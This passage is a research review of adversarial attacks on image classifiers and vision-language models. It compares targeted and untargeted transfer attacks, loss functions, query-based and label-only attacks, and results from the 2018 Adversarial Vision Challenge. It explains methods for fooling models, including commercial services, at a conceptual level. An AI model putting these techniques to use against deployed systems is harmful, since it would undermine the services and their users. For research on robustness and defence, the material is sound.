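Untargeted attacks have also improved since 2017, so comparing new targeted attacks with old untargeted ones would overstate the relative strength of targeted attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. By default, they ran untargeted attacks for 10 steps and targeted ones for 300, which suggests that researchers have learned not to stop targeted attacks too early. The tests again used the 1,000 contest images and a budget of 16/255.

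VGG-16 misclassified 57.9% of the images made on ResNet-50 with the 2017 momentum method, and Inception v3 misclassified 37.4%. With GRA, a newer untargeted attack, the error rates were 84.6% and 81.9%. Targeted attacks using the logit loss, also made on ResNet-50, produced the target label on 62.7% of images on VGG-16 and 9.4% on Inception v3. GRA's rate was therefore higher by about 22 points on VGG-16 and by more than 70 on Inception v3. The comparison is rough, because the image sizes differed and an error rate can include mistakes that a model makes without any attack, but the difference between the two gaps is too large to come from such details.

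Hit rates depend heavily on how closely the attacker's models resemble the victim. When Zhao and colleagues attacked several source models together and tested the results on a relative of some of them, 100 steps with the logit loss gave an average hit rate of 88.1%, and cross-entropy gave 87.7%. TSAIL's hit rates of 17% to 22% on normally trained models came from a similar experiment, although some of its source models were adversarially trained. In a harder version of Zhao and colleagues' test, where the victim shared no architecture with the source models, the logit loss was well ahead of cross-entropy, and Inception v3 was again the hardest to fool. *TransferBench*, a later benchmark of attacks that use several models, criticizes earlier tests as too optimistic because they neglected the choice of source models and robust victims.

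The choice of target matters too. Zhao and colleagues varied the target from the class that the model ranked second on the clean image down to the one it ranked last:

| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 71.0% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 52.8% |

A targeted attack is nearly an untargeted one when the target is the second-ranked class, and cross-entropy looks like the better loss in that case. The logit loss is about twice as good as cross-entropy when the target is the least-likely class, so a test that used only easy targets would have missed most of the improvement.

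An average transfer rate is also a poor predictor for any single image. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated the chance of transfer for each input. The mean was 0.08 for untargeted attacks and 0.02 for targeted ones. A very small number of inputs had a chance of 0.8 or more of transferring an untargeted error, but none had a chance above 0.6 of transferring its target label.

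Some of the remaining difficulty of targeted attacks probably comes from their goal. When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, the logit attack produced recognizable features of the target class. They infer that a targeted attack has to add features that different models, and people, associate with the target, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing subtle patterns that mean nothing to a person.

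Another of their experiments fits this account. For each ImageNet class, they made a single perturbation from a plain grey image and added it unchanged to all 1,000 photographs. On VGG-16, the model used to make the perturbations, the photographs received the chosen label 65.9% of the time, averaged over all classes. The perturbations must therefore have contained features of the target class that did not depend on the photograph. On Inception v3, perturbations made in the same way worked only 4.7% of the time, so the effect varies between networks.

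### When the target is not a class

Zhao and colleagues also tried 100 of their targeted images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels for a picture. They counted a targeted success if the target appeared anywhere in the list and an untargeted success if the true label was missing from it, treating labels of similar meaning as the same. Replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss raised the targeted success rate from 7% to 18% but left the untargeted rate at 51%.

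The 51% comes from images made for a targeted attack, and an attack designed only to remove the true label might have scored higher. A list can also contain both the target and the true label, which would count as a targeted success but an untargeted failure. The same could happen with the similarity scores for compiled functions.

Accepting several labels also complicates newer results. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses a generative model, guided by ResNet-50, to produce whole adversarial images and tests them on five other classifiers. Its best method placed the target among the tested classifier's five most probable labels in 30.1% of cases on average. This test is easier than requiring the target to come first, and the images have no fixed perturbation budget, so we can't tell from the 30.1% whether targeted transfer has improved or worsened since 2021. The paper also reports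 a rate that excludes images whose clean version already had the target in the top five, which is a sensible correction for such a loose criterion.

Targeted attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in free text, depart further from the original definition. These models have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker describes the content they want the model to report, and a tester scores how similar the model's answer is to that description. The success rate then depends on the similarity threshold the tester chooses. If five answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.1, the same attack succeeds 80% of the time with a threshold of 0.3 and 40% of the time with a threshold of 0.5.

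A vague answer can also earn partial credit under a similarity score. "An animal standing on grass" resembles descriptions of many pictures, including some unattacked ones. A class hit rate gives no credit for a near miss, and a label drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes would match the target only 0.1% of the time. A similarity-based rate for a commercial vision-language model is therefore not comparable to the 62.7% for VGG-16, even if both papers call their attacks targeted.

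*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, proposes that attacks transfer less often when their targets are more precise. CIFAR-10 has ten labels to target, but there are about 10²⁶ possible transcripts of five English words. If the hypothesis is right, a loosely judged description could be an easier target than an ImageNet class, while an exact sentence would be much harder.

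### Attacks that may query the model

An attacker who can submit images and see the model's outputs does not have to rely on transfer. If the model returns a score for every class, the attacker can measure how close an image is to achieving the attack's goal. Zheng and colleagues measure this with a margin between two classes' scores, much like the one in the Carlini-Wagner loss. The margin can shrink before the label changes, so a targeted attack can start from the clean image and use the scores to guide its changes.

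Zheng and colleagues tested targeted and untargeted attacks with the same perturbation limits, but allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. They set the higher limit because most targeted attacks would have failed to produce even one adversarial example with 10,000 queries. If both kinds of attack had been limited to 10,000, the gap in success rates would therefore have been close to total for many methods. The target was the class with the median score, so it was neither especially easy nor the hardest available.

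The targeted attacks used more queries and succeeded less often, even with ten times the allowance. The average number of queries covers only successful attacks, so it probably understates the difference. Better methods have helped here too. Among attacks that use only the model's final label, those published after 2020 reached their targets more often and with fewer queries than earlier ones.

Seeing only the label makes a targeted attack harder because attempts that don't reach the target class reveal nothing about where it lies. In the three-class example from the start, C's boundary is at a distance of 1 from the origin. An attacker who tries points closer than that will sometimes see the label B, but never C. With 1,000 classes and thousands of pixels, large enough random changes will often produce some wrong label, but almost never the one the attacker wants.

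Attacks of this kind therefore start from an input that already has the required label and move it towards the original image, checking at each step that the label is still acceptable. An untargeted attack can sometimes start from a noisy version of the original. A targeted attack can start more reliably from a real image of the target class, but that image usually looks nothing like the original. The targeted attack therefore starts much further away and uses more of its queries to get close.

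### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 competition with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. It used small photographs in 200 classes. In both attack tracks, an attack could query each defence up to 1,000 times per image and saw only the label. Its score was the median L2 distance between the original and adversarial images, measured against the five best defences, so lower was better. If an attack failed on an image, it received the distance from the original to a plain grey image.

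Brendel and colleagues reported that the targeted perturbations were "substantially larger than the untargeted ones", but they based this on only three example photographs. For each photograph, they compared the smallest perturbations that the five winning attacks in each track found against the three best defences. Those defences had won by resisting untargeted attacks, so choosing them should have reduced the difference, if it had any effect. The targeted perturbations also contained visible pieces of the target class, such as dog faces and parts of a pizza, much like the patterns that Zhao and colleagues later saw.

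The entry by Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann allows a closer comparison of the two goals because it used the same method for both. They computed a promising direction on their own models, moved the image along it until the defence gave a suitable label, and then refined the result with further queries. The method won the untargeted track. In the targeted track it often found no adversarial image, and in those cases the final version submitted a training image of the target class.

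This is unsurprising because a straight line away from a photograph usually leaves the region of the true label eventually, but may never enter the region of one particular class. Liu and colleagues had seen this when they mapped the labels around one photograph.

Rony and Hafemann still came third in the targeted track. The score was a median, so an attack could fail on a minority of images without its ranking suffering much. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl came second with an attack that took random steps near the defence's boundary. The steps favoured smooth patterns and the gradient direction of two models that the organizers had supplied. The attack sampled a broad region around that gradient instead of following it exactly, so its models needed much less careful training than those of most rivals.
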